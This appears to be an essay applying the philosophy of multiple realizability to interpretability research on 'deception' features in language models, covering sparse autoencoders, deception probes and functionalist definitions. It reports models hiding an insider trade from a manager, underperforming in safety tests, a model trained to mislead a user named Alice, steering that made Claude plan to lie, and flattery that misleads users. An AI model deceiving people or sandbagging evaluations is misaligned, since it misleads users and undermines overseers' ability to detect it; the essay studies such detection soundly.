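# Multiple realizability of helpfulness and deception across AI models, layers and dictionaries

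## The question and the terms it needs

Multiple realizability is the possibility that different kinds of state fill the same role in different systems. Philosophers of mind use the idea to argue that a mental state such as pain need not be the same physical state in every creature that feels it. A version of the problem arises in research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers look inside these models for whatever corresponds to words like "deception" and "helpfulness", and what they find differs between models and sometimes between searches. Both words are value terms, meaning that they describe what a system does and also evaluate it.

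GemmaScope is a public set of tools for inspecting Google's Gemma 2 models, with long numbered lists of the things the tools pick out inside them. Number 14971 on one list is labeled "deception and betrayal". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether it and several others were active while a model lied. If someone ran the tool again on the same model and text, changing only the random numbers it starts from, the new list might contain nothing that resembles number 14971. For Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, DeLeeuw and colleagues used a different list, with an entry for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". We can't tell from the labels alone whether that entry has anything in common with number 14971. If "deception" referred to number 14971 in Gemma, it is hard to say what the word refers to in Llama, or in Gemma after the second run.

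### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer below produced and outputs a modified set. The list of numbers a layer computes for one piece of input is called an activation. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside these networks, works largely with the geometry of that space.

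Many neurons, the single numbers in the list, respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe simply. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes how much of the field looks instead for directions, which are lines in the space of activations that combine many neurons. To read an activation $a$ along a direction $d$, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results ($a \cdot d$). Researchers treat a high value as a sign that something is strongly present. Here, a feature is a property of a model's activations that such a reading is supposed to pick out.

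There are two common ways to find a direction. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, using labels the researcher supplies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a typical method. The researcher instructs the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and follows both instructions with the same words ("The blue whale is the..."). The probe learns whatever separates the two sets of activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained several kinds of deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on concealed insider trading and on deliberate underperformance in safety tests. The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen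 deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

The other way needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that consists almost entirely of zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

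$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

where $b$ is a constant and each $d_i$ is a learned direction. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero. Each position $i$ is a latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary of that SAE. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many readable latents from a model with a single layer, and other groups have since trained dictionaries with millions of latents on commercial models. The latents come out of training without names. Typically a second language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description, so the label "deception and betrayal" is a guess from samples.

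Once researchers have a direction, they can also intervene on it. Steering means adding the direction to a model's activations, or holding a latent at a chosen value, and watching how the output changes. Ablation means removing the direction.

Training starts from random numbers, and a seed is the number that fixes them. Both models and SAEs have seeds. An SAE improves step by step from its starting point, and because the error it minimises has many local low points, two seeds can end in two different dictionaries. The order of the latents is arbitrary as well, which makes it pointless to compare number 14971 in one dictionary with number 14971 in another. Researchers compare directions instead, usually by cosine similarity:

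$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a value of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired every latent of one SAE with exactly one latent of another to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. In two dictionaries for the small model Pythia 160M, a latent for percent signs was paired with another percent-sign latent at a similarity of 0.75. A latent for abbreviated country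 names in citations of US Supreme Court cases was paired, at only 0.10, with a latent for fragments of letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose call unmatched latents orphans. The Supreme Court latent was interpretable even though the other dictionary had no counterpart for it, since its description predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1.

Researchers cannot directly use the cosine to compare features from two different models, because the models' activations may be lists of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the entries have no common meaning. They have to compare how the features respond to the same texts instead. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this by looking for correlated features.

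### The identity claim

The identity claim is that a value term, applied to models, refers to one specific internal feature. For deception, this means that there is some feature F that the word "deception" refers to in any model that deceives.

This is stronger than the claim that deception is detectable. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe the easiest case for someone building a detector, a feature that must activate whenever the model deceives or lies. Such a feature could be a cause of the deception or a side product of it. A side product could serve as a perfect detector and still not be what "deception" means, just as an interrogator may catch liars by their stress although a person can lie without feeling any. By default, Smith and colleagues expect models to implement the simpler kinds of deception through separate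 mechanisms with no common part, so they do not expect even a side product that would detect all of them.

The identity claim is more often assumed than argued for. Paulo and Belrose trace it to the hope of listing every feature in a model and using the list to check that the model will never lie. That hope seems to require one objective way to decompose a network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the required list a canonical set of units, and argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs do not find one. The set would have to be unique, complete and atomic. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines these terms to mean that the set does not vary across runs, contains every necessary feature, and has units that cannot be divided. Such a list would at least make the identity claim easy to test.

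Studies of other topics can also presuppose that a latent's label is accurate. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) suppressed and amplified latents related to deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B. The model almost always affirmed that it had experiences when these latents were suppressed, and mostly denied it when they were amplified. Anyone who takes this as evidence about whether the reports are sincere assumes that the labels describe the latents correctly.

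The identity claim can be about one model or about all models. The general version relies on universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes as a widespread assumption in the field. Strong universality is the hypothesis that all models converge on the same basic units, which would be enough to support the general claim. Weak universality is the narrower hypothesis that models with similar tasks, data and architecture learn similar features. If only the weak form is true, a model trained differently enough could contain nothing that matches F.

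### Three sources of mismatch

Suppose a search for F fails, and the "deception" direction from one model, layer or dictionary has no counterpart in another. The conclusion depends on what changed between the two searches.

If the model changed, there are two systems, each with its own training and activations. One feature may do in Gemma what a quite different feature does in Llama. One role would then have two realizers, which is very nearly the philosophers' standard case of two creatures with differently built nervous systems who are both in pain. Two networks with the same architecture but different training seeds also count as two systems.

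If only the layer changed, there is still one system. A model computes its next word by passing activations up through all its layers. A direction that separates honest from deceptive text near the bottom and an unrelated one that does so near the top are therefore parts of the same process, and the lower one may well be a cause of the upper one. Similarly, when a person burns her hand, nerves in the arm and regions of the brain are both active, and nobody concludes that her pain has two realizers. The mismatch still makes it awkward for a defender of the identity claim to choose which layer holds the referent. The referent may not be in a single layer at all, since researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, suspect that large models spread many features over several layers.

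Changing only the dictionary's seed or size leaves the model's activations exactly the same and changes only how the dictionary describes them. For example, Anthropic's team trained dictionaries of about one, four and 34 million latents on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, which became two in the next and eleven in the largest. It would be odd to infer from this that the model realizes San Francisco in three ways.

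So a mismatch between dictionaries is not an instance of multiple realizability, though it can still weaken the identity claim in another way. Anyone who says that "deception" refers to feature 14971 needs a reason to prefer the run that produced that feature. One possible reason is that the network has a true decomposition and this run came closer to it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a true decomposition. They point out that biologists describe one organism at the level of cells, organs or molecules without asking which description is the real one, and decompositions of a network may likewise be better or worse only for a purpose. If that is right, a better SAE would not settle which feature is F, because the answer depends on the purpose. Otherwise, the instability comes from present tools, and defenders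 of the identity claim can wait for better ones.

Careless experiments do not separate these cases. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 using the GemmaScope dictionaries. The DeepMind team told them that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this. The apparent agreement between layers may have come partly from the shared seed.

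### What a "deception" latent may track

The best-known latents of this kind come from the same 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet by Anthropic's team. Among millions of latents, they found one that responds to descriptions of people fooling, tricking or deceiving others, one for people or institutions misleading the public, one for seeming benign while being dangerous, and one for biding one's time and hiding one's strength. The team trained the dictionaries on a sample of ordinary text that contained no conversations between a user and an assistant. A latent that is active on a novel about a swindler tracks deception as a subject, and any model trained on enough stories of betrayal should have some way to represent that subject. The team likewise said that the existence of the latents was unsurprising and that the interesting question was when they activate.

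A model might represent deception without representing that it is itself deceiving someone. Williams and colleagues set out the usual philosophical definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief in another agent. Lying is narrower and requires asserting what one does not believe. Both definitions require intentions, and lying also requires beliefs. Whether language models have either is highly controversial. Still, something in a model might distinguish "this character is lying" from "the answer I am giving is false and the user will believe it". DeLeeuw and colleagues found hints that latents with the right label can miss this difference. They had models play a game in which a player wins by denying their secret role. Latent 14971 and others with labels such as "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies, while one labelled "secrecy in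 interactions" was reliably active. They call their findings preliminary, and they ran only a small number of trials per model.

Probes raise the same doubt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that one type of probe detects when a model is working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not the model then manages to deceive, and suggests using such probes to monitor intent. A simpler explanation is that the probe might be responding to the subject matter, since a prompt that asks for deception also mentions it. Smith and colleagues argue that it is also unclear whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. High accuracy does not settle which explanation is right. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes the long-standing point that an accurate probe may not be detecting the property it is named for.

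A disposition to deceive is a tendency to act deceptively under certain conditions, and a model has it even when those conditions are absent. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. This model is disposed to mislead Alice even while it talks to Bob, when it may have no internal activity that corresponds to misleading. When it talks to Alice, it may be giving a trained response without representing what she will believe. An activation is measured on one input at one moment, so no single reading can be a disposition, although a feature might be part of what underlies one.

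These things can be causally connected, which is one reason people confuse them. When Anthropic's team held a latent for secrecy and discretion at five times its normal maximum, Claude planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. So a latent they had identified from texts about secrecy changed the model's behavior. In another test, the model was asked to forget a word and falsely claimed it had. Turning up a latent for internal conflict or one for openness and honesty made it admit the truth, though neither had "deception" in its label.

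"Deception" also implies a judgement that may not be visible inside the model. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information the model has: one conceals a dangerous capability from regulators, one keeps back the home addresses of public figures, and one holds back a diagnosis to send a user with chest pain to emergency care. A search for concealment could flag all three, but only the first is clearly one a developer should remove. Helpfulness has the same difficulty, since giving out an address helps one person and harms another.

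A word like "deception" could refer to one of two things in a model. The first is a single feature that is the same wherever the word applies. In that case, failing to find a matching feature would mean that researchers had looked in the wrong place, used a poor instrument, or studied a model that does not deceive.

The other is that it refers to a role, which is a pattern of typical causes and effects. For example, deception typically arises when a false belief would serve some goal, and it leads to outputs that produce that belief. Different features could fill this role in Gemma and in Llama, and both models could still deceive in the same sense of the word.

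## The philosophical argument against one referent, and the replies to it

The dispute over whether a mental word can name one physical state began with pain. In the 1950s, some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes in the same way that water is H2O. Polger (2024) explains in *Multiple Realizability* that all water is H2O and all H2O is water, so a brain theory of pain needs a kind of brain state that occurs whenever pain does, and only then.

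Putnam set out what the brain theory requires in *The Nature of Mental States*, first published in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates". There would have to be a physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in whenever the creature is in pain, whether it is a mammal, a reptile, an octopus or a creature from another planet. No creature that cannot feel pain could ever be in that state. Putnam accepted that such a state was possible. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells and ended up with nearly the same structure, and pain might have converged in the same way. But he thought it unlikely, and the theory was supposed to cover every psychological state. It would be refuted if even one, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses.

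Universality is a similar hypothesis about networks, with training in place of evolution. The identity claim for one value term is more modest than the theory Putnam attacked, since "deception" could refer to one feature even if "helpfulness" did not. His remarks about evidence still apply. We judge from an animal's behavior that it is hungry. When two animals behave alike, we have some reason to think their inner states have similar causes and effects, and a much weaker reason to think the physical details match. The same goes for two chatbots that mislead users in similar ways.

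Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than physics. His example is Gresham's law, the economic generalization that bad money drives out good. The law concerns monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a check. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or", and would have to include currencies that nobody has invented yet. Fodor concluded that every particular exchange can be a physical event even though exchanges in general match no physical kind. Likewise, each deceptive answer from a language model can come from particular activations that a researcher might trace, even if no activation pattern is common to all deceptive answers.

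### The argument restated for deception

The same reasoning yields an argument against the identity claim:

1. "Deception" applies in one sense to every model that deceives.
2. If the word in that sense refers to one feature F, then a model is deceiving exactly when F is active in it.
3. There are, or could be, two models that deceive and share no feature that is active exactly when they deceive.
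4. So "deception" does not refer to one feature.

The conclusion follows only if "feature" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. Williams and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers use the word both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Two models could both represent that somebody is deceiving somebody, and so have the same content, even if their vehicles have nothing in common. If step 2 is about contents and step 3 is about vehicles, the argument fails.

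Even among vehicles, "the same feature" could mean the same direction, the same response to a set of texts, or the same causes and effects within the computation. Step 3 has to be true on every reading that a defender of the identity claim could reasonably choose, so an unmatched latent is not enough to establish it.

### How a word can refer to something hidden

The word "deception" could refer to a feature even though people used it for centuries before anyone built a language model, and most people who use it today could not say what an activation is. Putnam had an answer to objections based on this kind of ignorance. A cook can know that the stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. The cook's ignorance shows only that there are two concepts, and two concepts can pick out one property.

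In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Putnam explained how a word can refer to something its users have not yet discovered. On their account, speakers introduce a word like "water" by applying it to samples, such as the liquid in a river or a well, and intend it to cover whatever has the same underlying nature. Chemists later found that this nature is H2O. A liquid on another planet that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical structure would not be water.

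For language models, the samples would be cases everyone agrees are deception, such as a model that hides an insider trade from its manager. "Deception" would refer to whatever feature underlies these cases, even if nobody had found it. This is probably the best account of how the identity claim could be true.

But people learned the word "deception" from the behavior of other people. If the word refers to whatever underlies those samples, it refers to something in human brains, and no language model deceives anyone. To avoid this, the defender has to use samples from models instead, or describe the underlying nature so abstractly that brains and networks can share it, which comes close to describing a role. The samples from models also share much besides deception. A model that hides an insider trade is also writing about finance, answering a superior and perhaps playing a character from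 its prompt, and something inside it underlies each of these activities.

"Deception" also differs from "water" in how we would apply it if the hidden nature were different. Suppose a new model deliberately gets a user to believe something false, and researchers establish that the model does not have F. Most people would still say that the user was deceived, and would conclude that F is not what deception is. In this respect the word seems closer to "poison" or "lock", which we apply to things because of what they do.

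### Jade

Samples that share a name can also turn out to have two underlying natures. People used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different molecular structures. Fodor had concluded from multiple realizability that psychology is an independent science with its own kinds, such as pain. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that Fodor and others had not followed the consequences of multiple realizability far enough, because if pain has many different realizers, it is no more a scientific kind than jade is.

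His reason concerns evidence. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found all of them green, so "jade is green" looks well confirmed. Then someone checks the records and discovers that every piece was jadeite. The observations still support "jadeite is green", but they aren't evidence about nephrite. If they supported a claim about all jade, then by the same reasoning they would support the claim that everything that is either jadeite or a raven is green, since every green piece of jadeite belongs to that group too. They would then be evidence that ravens are green.

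An "or" causes this trouble only when it joins things whose relevant properties depend on different structures. Emeralds are all either African or non-African, but green African emeralds are still good evidence that the rest are green, because emeralds from everywhere are alike in the ways that affect their color.

Kim then imagined Martians who feel pain through a very different mechanism from ours. If experiments showed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans, and this were due to the wiring of the human brain, the result would give us no reason to expect the same of Martians. A study of deception in one model has the same limit. Removing a "deception" direction from Llama might make its answers honest in thousands of trials. But if Gemma deceives through another mechanism, those trials are like a sample of jade that contains only jadeite. They are strong evidence about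 Llama but don't show what would happen in Gemma.

In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock denied that Kim's conclusion follows, and the comparison with jade may be too pessimistic for language models. Developers train chatbots on similar text and reward them for similar answers. This training mostly shapes behavior and leaves the mechanism open, so quite different mechanisms could end up with similar effects for a common reason. A generalization about when models deceive might then hold for both Gemma and Llama. But because it would be about behavior, it would not justify assuming that an intervention that works on Llama's activations has a counterpart in Gemma.

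According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, critics of the argument first disputed what follows from multiple realizability, and only more recently began to dispute multiple realizability itself. Defenders of the identity claim can make either reply.

### Identity relative to a kind of system

David Lewis gave an early reply in a review of Putnam's paper. He argued that "pain" might refer to one state in humans and another in octopuses, just as "the winning number" might refer to 17 in one lottery and 137 in another. The winning number is still a number in each lottery, and pain could likewise be a physical state in each species.

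Kim made the idea more exact. Let $M$ be a mental state, $T$ a type of physical structure and $P$ a physical property. Then the identity theorist needs only a law of the form

$$T(x) \rightarrow (M(x) \leftrightarrow P(x))$$

which means that anything with structure $T$ is in state $M$ exactly when it has property $P$. Octopuses can have a different $T$ and a different $P$. On this view, deception in Llama would be one feature, $F_L$, and deception in Gemma would be another, $F_G$.

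An obvious objection in the human case is that people's brains differ, and one person's brain changes with age and injury. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls variation within one person multiple realizability "in a token system over times", and points out that it could leave every individual with a list of realizers for each mental state. Kim replied that each person still has some structure on which their psychology depends at any given time. It might just be that too few people share a structure for research on it to be worthwhile.

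This reply works better for language models than for people. Every copy of Llama 3.3 70B has the same weights (the numbers set during training), and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so the type is sharply defined. It also has many members.

The drawback is that the identity claim becomes much narrower. There may be as many referents as models, and a version of Llama trained further on new data is a new type, in which researchers would have to look for the feature again. Kim's formula also gives no reason to prefer one dictionary's candidate for $F_L$ to another's. And if Smith and colleagues are right to expect that models use separate mechanisms for the simpler kinds of deception, $P$ is already a list of mechanisms for Llama alone. Kim allowed that a single system could have alternative mechanisms for one state, and thought $P$ would then be the property of having at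 least one of them at work.

### A list of features as the referent

A defender of one referent for all models can say that "deception" refers to the property of having $F_G$ active, or $F_L$, or the corresponding feature of some other model. Putnam considered a similar reply about pain and dismissed it in one sentence as ad hoc.

Kim thought the proposal to identify pain with a disjunction of its realizers deserved more consideration. Functionalists hold that to be in pain is to have some state that plays the pain role. Suppose that only $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ can play it. Then having a state that plays the role is the same as having $N_1$ or $N_2$ or $N_3$. On Kim's view these are two descriptions of one property, so a functionalist cannot reject the disjunction as artificial and keep the role as a respectable scientific kind.

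Fodor objects that lists do not fit into laws. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat, but it doesn't seem to be a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat. A list could still be useful for monitoring AI systems. A company could keep one detector for each of its models and investigate whenever a model's detector responds. But the list would not help with next year's model, because nothing about $F_G$ and $F_L$ determines what the next entry should be.

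We also need to explain what puts a feature on the list. A feature for secrecy may be active during many of Llama's lies. To explain why $F_L$ belongs on the list and the secrecy feature does not, we have to mention what $F_L$ does in Llama. Ned Block raised the same problem for pain, asking what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answered that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and that functionalists cannot offer anything more either. So the list may be the referent, but features are included on it because of the role they play.

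Kim offered a harsher alternative to such lists. We could keep the concept of pain, with shared criteria for using the word, and accept that it does not pick out a property. There would still be pains, just as there are tables, although no science has laws about tables as such. Kim mentions that people already discuss ethical words this way. Everyone understands "good", but philosophers disagree about whether goodness is a property. Since "deception" and "helpfulness" are partly evaluative, the alternative is less strange for them than for "pain". Models would still deceive people, and every case would have causes inside the model, but the cases would not belong to one internal kind.

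### Matching the grain

Bechtel and Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997; longer version 1999) that much of the apparent evidence for multiple realization comes from a double standard. When philosophers compare humans with octopuses, they describe the mental state coarsely and the brain finely. They count both animals as hungry because both seek food, even though the animals seek different food in different ways, but they count the brains as different because of the details. If we describe mental states and brains at the same level of detail, they match one to one. A coarse description gives one kind of hunger and one kind of brain activity across both species, and a fine description gives two of each.

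Bechtel and Mundale drew their evidence from how neuroscientists work. Early in the 20th century, Korbinian Brodmann studied the brains of 55 species and gave corresponding areas of the cortex the same number in each. Researchers have learned much of what they know about human vision from macaques. Brain-imaging studies average results from many people, which would show very little if each person's brain worked in its own way.

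Claims about deception in models do seem to mix coarse and fine grains. The word "deception" broadly covers a concealed trade, deliberate underperformance on a test and a false denial in a game, while Paulo and Belrose made a very fine-grained comparison, between single directions. A coarser feature might be any direction in a model's middle layers that separates its honest answers from its deceptive ones, and perhaps Gemma and Llama both have such a direction.

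The difficulty is deciding how coarsely to define the feature. A model computes its answers from its activations, so honest and deceptive answers will nearly always go with some difference in activations. If any such difference counts as the feature, the identity claim is trivially true of every model. Putnam's second requirement, that F be absent whenever a model is not deceiving, rules this out. Bechtel and Mundale answer that the right grain depends on the purpose of the comparison. That is reasonable, but it means an engineer who wants to remove deception from one model and a regulator who wants a standard for all models may need different features.

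The neuroscience is also weaker support than it looks. Bechtel and Mundale stress that neuroscientists use psychological function to draw the boundaries between brain areas, so some of the match between areas and functions results from how the areas were defined. Probes have the same weakness. A researcher who trains a deception probe on each of ten models will get ten "deception directions", which share a name because the researcher used the same labels.

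*Testing Multiple Realizability* also objects that evidence against multiple realizability should come from similar traits that arose independently, not from brain areas that two species inherited from a common ancestor. Similarly, if two versions of Llama fine-tuned from the same weights share a deception direction, both may have inherited it from those weights. Models that different companies trained from separate random starting weights are a better test, though even these learn from much of the same text.

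### Which differences count

Lawrence Shapiro asked in 2000 what makes two realizers different, using corkscrews as one example. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design differ in material, but both are rigid and pull the cork in the same way. A waiter's corkscrew, with its single lever, and a winged one, with two arms, pull it by different means. Shapiro counts only the second pair as multiple realization, because only those two differ in the properties by which they perform the function. In a 2016 book, he and Polger developed a fuller test. Roughly, two things must do the same job and belong to different kinds at the lower level, and the lower-level difference must be in how they do the job. It must also exceed the ordinary variation expected among things of that sort.

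Polger describes a disputed case from neuroscience in which researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. Critics replied that the ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So it was doubtful both that the function was the same and that the realizer was relevantly different. Both points need checking in language models as well.

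Take first a copy of a model in which someone has rotated the space of activations and adjusted the weights to compensate. If $Q$ is the rotation, each activation $a$ becomes $Qa$ and the deception direction $d$ becomes $Qd$. The cosine similarity between $d$ and $Qd$ can be 0. But a rotation does not change the product of two directions:

$$(Qd) \cdot (Qa) = d \cdot a$$

Every reading along the new direction therefore equals the old one, and the copy produces the same outputs by the same steps. By Shapiro's standard, this is not multiple realization, because the new numbers, like the aluminum in the corkscrew, don't change how the thing works.

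Suppose that one model has a single feature for deception where another has two, one for false statements and one for misleading omissions. If all later steps in the second model depend only on the sum of the two features, both models deceive in the same way. If the split is only in the dictionary, as with San Francisco, the models don't differ. If the two features lead to separate later steps, such as one that invents an answer and another that drops a sentence, the models would work differently, but we can't learn that from the number of features alone.

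Multiple realization is clearest when two models use different algorithms. Two models might both aim to stop a manager from learning about a trade. One considers several replies, predicts what the manager would believe after each, and picks the reply that hides the trade. The other starts from the false belief it wants the manager to hold and works backwards to a reply that would support it. Their answers could be identical, yet disabling the comparison of replies would stop the first model from deceiving, while the second has no such comparison to disable. Williams and colleagues note that a common reason for looking inside models is that one task can have many algorithms. A skeptic could still search for situations in which only one of the two models manages to deceive, and argue that their functions, like those of the ferrets, are not quite the same.

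Shapiro also argued that in cases of genuine multiple realization, the more two mechanisms differ, the less we should expect to learn about both at once, beyond the function that defines them. For example, we already know that all corkscrews remove corks, because that function defines a corkscrew. Similarly, we already know that every model that deceives tries to mislead somebody.

### Networks without a feature for deception

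The replies so far assume that each model has a feature, or at least a short list of features, that implements deception. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but it doesn't follow that they represent everything this way, or that a complete list of features would describe everything a model does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something tacitly, through the way it tends to act, without any inner item that represents it. A chess player probably needs an inner representation of the board, but may not need one of the rule for how knights move. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It may prefer a move because the positions that follow came out better in a long search. Parts of the network encode facts about a position, but the reason for the choice may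 not be stored anywhere in the program.

A language model could mislead people in a similar way. Suppose it flatters users, leaves out awkward facts and sounds more confident than it should, and each habit has a separate origin in its training. Together, these habits regularly give users a false belief that keeps them using the product. The model need not have any feature that represents misleading someone. One could deny that this is deception, since the usual definition requires an intention to mislead. But an intention might be tacit, and then the model could deceive without F or any substitute for it.

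Kim's formula would still apply, because something about the model's structure and activations would underlie its behavior. But $P$ might be the organization of most of the network. Identifying deception in Llama with the organization of most of Llama may be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone detect deception or remove it.

### What argument can settle

Figdor follows a common usage in which "multiple realizability" covers both possible and actual cases, while "multiple realization" covers only actual ones. Argument alone can establish some possible cases, and these are enough to refute the version of the identity claim on which "deception" refers to one particular list of numbers in all possible models. A rotated copy of a model would deceive just as the original does, with a different list. But the rotated copy is not evidence that actual models deceive by different means.

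If F is a step in a computation, rather than a list of numbers, we can't tell by reasoning alone whether real models share it. Polger reports that most theorists treat multiple realizability as an empirical claim, and Putnam presented his own theory as an empirical hypothesis. Putnam found it "overwhelmingly probable" that some state such as hunger has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses, but he did not measure any correlates. No one can rerun evolution from a different start to see whether pain evolves the same way. But researchers can retrain a neural network with a different seed, then check whether the new features respond to the same texts as the old ones and whether removing them has the same effect.

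## The reply that the term refers to a role

Functionalists define pain by what it does, so they can hold that "pain" means the same for humans and octopuses however much their bodies differ. Anyone who thinks that Gemma and Llama deceive through different features can give the same reply about "deception". The reply needs an account of how a word can get its meaning from a role. David Lewis gave the most exact one, comparing pain to the winning number in a lottery.

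### How a role can define a word

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduced the method with a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. In the detective's story, X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X fired three shots through the French windows as it went off. The guests have never heard these names before and the detective doesn't define them, but by the end the guests know what they mean, because each name stands for whoever filled one of three roles in the story. If the guests learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

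Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, had already set out the general procedure for scientific theories:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, $T[t_1, \dots, t_n]$, where $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the new words. Every other word in it must be one that people already understood.
2. Replace each new word with a variable, which gives $T[x_1, \dots, x_n]$. Any series of things that makes this true is a realization of the theory.
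3. Put "there are" at the front: $\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n\, T[x_1, \dots, x_n]$. This is the Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It has the same consequences as the original theory for anything we can state in the old words.
4. Define each new word as a name for the corresponding member of the one series that realizes the theory.

Nobody wrote down a theory that introduced "pain" or "belief", so Lewis proposed in 1972 to define these words by collecting platitudes about what causes mental states and what they lead to. He included only platitudes that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. A few may be false, so the definition requires only that most of them hold. Lewis called it a myth that our ancestors invented mental words as terms in a theory, but his working hypothesis was that the words mean what they would mean if the myth were true.

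Mental words also appear in each other's platitudes. Pain causes a desire to be rid of it, and a desire leads to action only together with beliefs. The procedure avoids circularity by defining all the mental words at once, using only words that are already understood. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, called this joint definition a package deal.

### The roles of deception and helpfulness

The platitudes about deception are easiest to find in the definitions philosophers have debated. James Mahon's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, begins with a dictionary definition of deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. This is too broad, since it includes a person who misreads a timetable and passes on the wrong time. The traditional definition rules this case out by requiring an intention to mislead. "Deceive" is also a success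 verb, like "persuade", so a lie that nobody believes hasn't deceived anyone.

Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, formalized the traditional definition of deception for AI. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a false proposition that it does not believe itself. They define belief and intention through behavior, so the definition can apply to a system whose internals nobody has examined. An agent believes a proposition if its choices depend on whether the proposition is true and it acts as it would if it had observed that the proposition was true. Roughly, it intends an outcome if another course of action would have served it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

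Under the test of Ward and colleagues, the model that hides an insider trade from its manager intends the manager to believe falsely that the trade is legitimate. If the manager were certain to believe this no matter what the model wrote, the model would gain nothing from a false report.

To put deception through Lewis's procedure, we can treat "belief", "goal" and "deception" as the new words, and "output", "hearer", "cause" and "false" as old ones. A rough theory then makes these claims about three states of a system:

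- $B$ reflects how things are, as far as the system's input shows it, and guides its outputs accordingly.
- $G$ makes the system favor outputs that tend to bring about a certain result.
- $D$ arises when a hearer's accepting some claim would serve $G$ although $B$ counts the claim as false. It leads to outputs that would get the hearer to accept the claim, and it goes away when the hearer's accepting it would no longer serve $G$.

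Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, writes out a definition of this kind for a toy theory of pain. In the toy theory, sitting on a tack causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and the two together cause a person to say "ouch". To be in pain is then to be in some state $P$ such that, for some other state $Q$, tacks cause $P$, $P$ causes $Q$, and both cause "ouch". In the same form, a system $x$ is in the state that the theory calls deception if

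$$\exists B\,\exists G\,\exists D\,\big(T[B, G, D] \text{ holds in } x \;\wedge\; x \text{ is in } D\big)$$

None of the mental words appears in this formula, and it mentions no layer, direction or latent.

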